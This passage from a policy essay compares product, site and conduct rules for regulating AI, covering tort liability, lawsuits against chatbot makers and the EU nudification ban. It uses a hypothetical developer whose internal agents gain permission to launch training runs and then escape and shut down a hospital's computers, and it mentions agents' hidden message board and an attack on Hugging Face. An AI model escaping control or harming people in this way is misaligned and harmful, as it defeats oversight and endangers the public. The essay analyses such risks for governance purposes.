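Courts face a similar choice between products and conduct when someone sues over harm that has already happened. American law differs between states, but the three main routes are roughly as follows:

| | Negligence | Defective product | Abnormally dangerous activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Someone to whom the company owed a duty of care | An injured user or bystander | Someone injured by the danger that makes the activity abnormal |
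| What they must prove | The company was careless, and this caused the harm | The product was defective when it left the seller, and the defect caused the harm | The activity caused the harm, even if the company was careful |
| Does harm without a sale count? | Yes | Usually not, because the rule covers businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products | Yes |

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. These activities are uncommon and create large risks even when people take care. Weil thinks negligence is too narrow for AI. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a court might ask whether a developer had run the usual safety tests without asking whether it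 should have trained the model at all.

Kierans and colleagues are more hopeful about negligence. They cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat owner liable for not having a working radio receiver, although other owners commonly did without one. Following industry practice is therefore not always a defence. By this reasoning, leaving an internet connection open in a hacking test could well be negligent, since checking it would have taken very little effort. But Weil is right that a victim would struggle to prove negligence if nobody yet knew of a precaution that would have worked.

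Ordinary damages cannot deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or destroy the courts. Weil proposes awarding punitive damages after a near miss, a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. Suppose a catastrophe would do $5 trillion of damage, and the most a developer and its insurers could pay is $10 billion. If there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts could charge for the whole risk by adding $5 billion to the damages each time. If there were only ten, courts would have to add $500 billion each time, far more than the developer and its insurers could pay.

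Weil accepts that the method fails if near misses are rare, and in that case would consider requiring approval in advance, as for medicines. Courts would also have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, and neither developers nor regulators can do that reliably.

Kierans and colleagues would cap AI developers' liability to encourage them to accept federal certification and document their safety work. The caps would be similar to those in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the American nuclear industry must pay after an accident. Kierans and colleagues were not replying to Weil, who rejects this model because a company has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond the cap. That is a strong objection, but bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, without requiring any safety work in return.

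Strict liability for dangerous activities has other limits. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, restricts it to physical harm, which may leave out stolen data. Running AI agents is also becoming common, so a court might be more willing to call frontier training abnormally dangerous than everyday use. Victims also have to know whom to sue, which is impossible if they never notice the break-in.

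### Sorrel under these rules

Suppose Sorrel spends $3 billion a year on frontier research. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger, it is a covered developer before January and remains one even if it cancels the July launch. Depending on the duties legislators chose, it might have to report January's new internal use and March's new permission as major decisions. It would also have to protect its training methods and vet its staff all year, whichever model they were working on.

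A conduct rule on agents' authority would apply to Sorrel in March even if the company were a tenth of its size. If Sorrel gave a contractor a copy of the stronger version, the contractor would have its own duty to guard the weights. Hadfield's register would include the version Sorrel sells in July, but not the stronger one unless legislators extended registration to internal use.

A limit on perplexity would apply while Sorrel was pretraining the stronger version. If the loss approached the agreed limit, Sorrel would have to stop the run or show that it had reached the milestone for monitoring. The limit would not affect the March decision to let the model launch training runs, because that decision does not change the model's loss. Kaplan's measure of how much AI speeds up AI research might detect the change, though perhaps only after the agents had been working for some time.

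Suppose that in May, agents running on the stronger version escape and shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The patient's family would probably have no product claim, because Sorrel never sold or distributed that version. They could sue for negligence if Sorrel had left a connection open or ignored an alarm. If Sorrel had taken every known precaution, their best hope would be that the court accepted Weil's argument about abnormally dangerous activities. They would first have to find out that the agents were Sorrel's, and they might never find out unless a law required Sorrel to report the escape.

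## What product rules still do well

Most people encounter AI only as a product, and product rules are designed for the harms those products cause. Someone harmed by the version Sorrel sells from July would know which company to complain to, unlike the victims of an escaped agent.

### The lawsuits over chatbots

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight American states, including Arizona, Iowa and Nebraska, sued OpenAI under consumer protection and related laws. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states filed separately but share lawyers, and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They say the chatbot assisted with or failed to discourage suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged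 delusions. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and of making some models flattering and humanlike so that users would depend on them. Florida had filed a similar suit in June, and Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports another from Texas.

These claims are still allegations. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that every incident in the complaints may predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said in October that some of the protections in that version did not work as intended.

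A California court coordinated twelve cases brought by families against OpenAI in February 2026, according to the National Law Review, and private plaintiffs filed four more in October. In Raine v. OpenAI, one of the best known, the court had not yet decided whether OpenAI owed the family a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused the harm, according to Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims*.

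In an earlier case, a mother sued Character Technologies after her teenage son's suicide. The company's Character.AI app lets people talk to AI characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the lack of an age check, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it.

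The law professor Eric Goldman thinks this distinction is illusory, because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what the app does. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he also argues that the constitutional right to free speech prevents the government from requiring age checks online. The Supreme Court has since upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornographic websites, which weakens his objection, though a chatbot is a different kind of service.

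The ruling came before any evidence, when a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether the app was defective or caused the death. Mondaq treats even the product question as still open.

SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in a similar case in March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, although the court would not extend product liability to social media. A user can therefore win a case over a product's design under negligence, which is a rule about conduct.

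Compensation also depends on the seller staying in business. Character.AI's owner filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). Later victims of a bankrupt company may recover little, which is a good reason to check children's products before they go on sale.

### The EU's ban on nudification apps

A nudification app turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. Since 2 December 2026 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material.

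The EU ban on AI nudification apps is partly a product rule and partly a conduct rule. A company may not place a system on the market or put it into service if the system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited images. The same applies if the system lacks adequate safeguards and its design makes such images a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification". A general image generator can therefore stay on sale if its safeguards are adequate. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives abuse detection as an example of a safeguard. People and companies that use a system break the ban only if they use it to make the prohibited material.

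Regulators could not easily enforce the EU's ban on AI nudifiers against users alone. Nine of the ten most visited nudifier sites attracted 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). Identifying those visitors would take far more work than making ten sites install safeguards, and by then the images would already exist.

But those nine sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the ban took effect. Grüne (2026), Austria's Green party, complained that Austria had not named an authority to enforce the ban. One day is too short to judge a law, but the sites' continued availability shows that banning the sale of a product does not by itself take it off the market.

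### Release is easy to see

Regulators may not know about a developer's powerful internal system, but they will almost certainly notice a product it advertises. Outsiders can also test a public product without the company's help. Mantzarlis and a colleague uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a person to ten nudification sites. None refused it because of its content, eight began undressing the person without payment, and six produced a nude for free. By contrast, in May nobody outside OpenAI could have run a test that revealed its agents' message board.

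Testing from outside could not show what the sites would do with a real person's photograph, because the person in the test picture did not exist. Most of the sites seemed to rely on users ticking a box to confirm that they had consent. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators need either full information on how the sites process images or legal protection for tests that use photographs donated by real people.

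Visibility also helps less when the harm happens in private. Anyone can see that a chatbot is on sale, but a parent may not see their child's conversation with it about suicide in time to help. Product rules for chatbots therefore depend on the company to monitor for danger after release and report what it finds.

### Leverage over earlier work

A developer that wants to sell a model has to consider what the regulator will ask about its development. The AI Act, for example, requires documentation that includes details of the development process, and the AI Office can ask to see that documentation.

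A provider can argue that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk category. The European Commission says that if it rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from the moment the model passed the computing threshold. The provider therefore gains nothing by ignoring the duties until it loses the argument.

Lawsuits can also draw on decisions made before a product's release. In the Character.AI case, the mother also sued Google, where the technology had originated. She relied partly on Google's 2021 decision not to launch the model, after employees worried that users might read too much into what it wrote. The judge thought this could support an inference that Google knew the later product was defective. Goldman objects that Google or Character Technologies might have fixed the problem in the meantime, which the judge could not consider at that stage.

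Cases like this give a developer a reason to act on internal warnings, but also a reason to discourage staff from writing them down. Product law therefore works better alongside whistleblower protections.

The states suing OpenAI are trying to use consumer law in a similar way. They cite OpenAI's admissions about the attack on Hugging Face, and Iowa has added a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents. They also allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT had undergone adequate safety testing. If that argument succeeds, plaintiffs could use a company's promises to its customers to challenge carelessness in its laboratory. But OpenAI never planned to sell the model that did most of the damage, and a court may well decide that the model's behaviour has little to do with what ChatGPT's customers were promised.

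This leverage depends on the developer having something to sell. It is also weaker for general-purpose models in the EU than for drugs in the United States, because a company can release a model without the Commission's approval.

### Reaching foreign developers

The EU can decide what Sorrel sells in Europe, even though a European inspector cannot walk into its office in California. The European Commission says that a provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before placing a general-purpose model on the EU market. This gives officials someone in the EU to contact, even if the engineers and computers are all in America.

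Fines can also be based on revenue earned outside the EU. According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), the maximum for breaking the nudification ban is €35 million or 7% of a company's global annual turnover. A company with a global turnover of €20 billion could owe €1.4 billion.

A large fine does not deter a company that officials cannot find or that has no assets in Europe. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), an audit of sexual deepfakes of European politicians, reports that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often based offshore. Only one leading nudification site seemed to have closed when the ban began, and it was subject to Estonian law.

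Regulators can put pressure on the businesses that nudification sites depend on. The Commission has formally asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing the spread of nudification tools. Shultz and colleagues want the law to require app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve.

EU product rules are easier to enforce against a frontier developer than against a small offshore site, because the developer usually wants large European customers and can't easily hide from them. But it can still leave the European market. If Sorrel cancelled its European launch, the EU would lose most of its influence over the company, while a Californian regulator with powers over Sorrel's site would keep its influence.

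### Standards, monitoring and recall

Product law has institutions with experience in writing standards, monitoring markets and removing dangerous goods from sale. Good standards are specific enough to leave little room for dispute. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes EU specifications for medical tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV. These set out the number of experiments to run, who should administer the test, what to measure and the results the test must achieve.

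Nothing comparable existed for AI when Pouget and Zuhdi wrote. The European Commission's research body had assessed eight promising AI standards and rated the maturity and detail of all eight as middling or poor. Pouget and Zuhdi trace this partly to the technology. Engineers can check ordinary software one component at a time, but they have to judge most machine-learning systems by testing them, and test results are a poor guide to how a system will behave in new situations. Standards bodies were also reluctant to decide how much risk to a fundamental right, such as non-discrimination, was acceptable.

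That was in March 2024, but in 2026 AI standards were still so late that the EU postponed the duties that depend on them. Site rules would have much the same problem, since ALARP also relies on established good practice.

Attorneys general can already use consumer laws written long before chatbots. In August 2026, Meta agreed to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram in an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state, according to Fortune. The settlement can change products that millions of children use, even though it is not a finding that Meta broke the law. After Character.AI's bankruptcy, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office raised concerns about what would happen to users' privacy if the company sold its business or data (*AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

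Recall can work better for AI than for toys, as long as the model runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can change or withdraw it for every customer at once. A toy recall depends on parents returning the product, and some never do. The AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to change or withdraw a model.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them. At least two of the nudification sites sent users' photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, the name of a family of freely downloadable models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If the label is accurate, the sites could keep using their copies even after Alibaba withdrew the model. Officials can still act against the sites, which are themselves AI systems on the market. The publisher of the weights is harder to hold responsible, especially if the model needed substantial modification to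 make such images. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models too.

### Whether a release gate encourages secrecy

A law that makes release harder might encourage developers to keep their strongest models for themselves. Suppose approval would take three months and cost Sorrel $300 million in lost sales. Sorrel would probably still apply if it expected to earn billions from the model. It might not if the model was worth far more to its researchers than to customers, or if selling it would help competitors.

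There is no evidence that a legal restriction on release kept Anthropic's Mythos or Model 2 in-house, and American proposals for compulsory approval, such as the MONITOR Act, are not yet law. The effect is therefore plausible, but there has been little chance to test it.

If Congress passed such a law, researchers could compare how long developers used models internally before and after it took effect. They would need dates of first internal use, which companies do not have to publish. Legislators could also reduce the incentive to keep models in-house in advance, by requiring similar safety tests for internal use.

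METR, which considers testing before release necessary but insufficient, likewise wants developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use.

### Sorrel's customers

Product rules deal best with the risks that begin when Sorrel's customers get the restricted version in July. They do much less about what happens inside the company:

| Risk | What a product rule could do | What a site or conduct rule could do | Which works better |
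|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot encourages a depressed teenager to hide it from her parents | Require age checks, tests of such conversations and monitoring after launch | Guarding the data centre would not help; a negligence claim could follow the harm | Product |
| A customer makes fake nudes of a classmate | Require safeguards that cover every customer | Punish the customer, if the police can identify him | Product, with a conduct rule for the customer |
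| A clinic builds the model into a tool it is unsuited to | Make Sorrel tell the clinic about the model's limits | Require the clinic to use AI carefully, though it may not know what to check | Product, mostly |
| Somebody steals the stronger version | Little, because Sorrel never sells it | Make Sorrel guard the weights and report a theft | Site or conduct |
| In March, agents gain permission to launch training runs | Ask about it when Sorrel applies to sell a model | Require a review before Sorrel gives the permission | Site or conduct |

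The first three risks have little to do with how well Sorrel runs its site. A company could guard its model weights perfectly, keep its agents under control and still sell a chatbot that is bad for children.

Some dangers exist both before and after the July sale. If the model is good at finding weaknesses in software, Sorrel's own agents could misuse that ability in January, and a customer could misuse it in August. Sorrel could test for that ability in December and use the results to choose precautions for its staff. It would still need new tests in June, because the version on sale has different safeguards and many more people will want to get around them.
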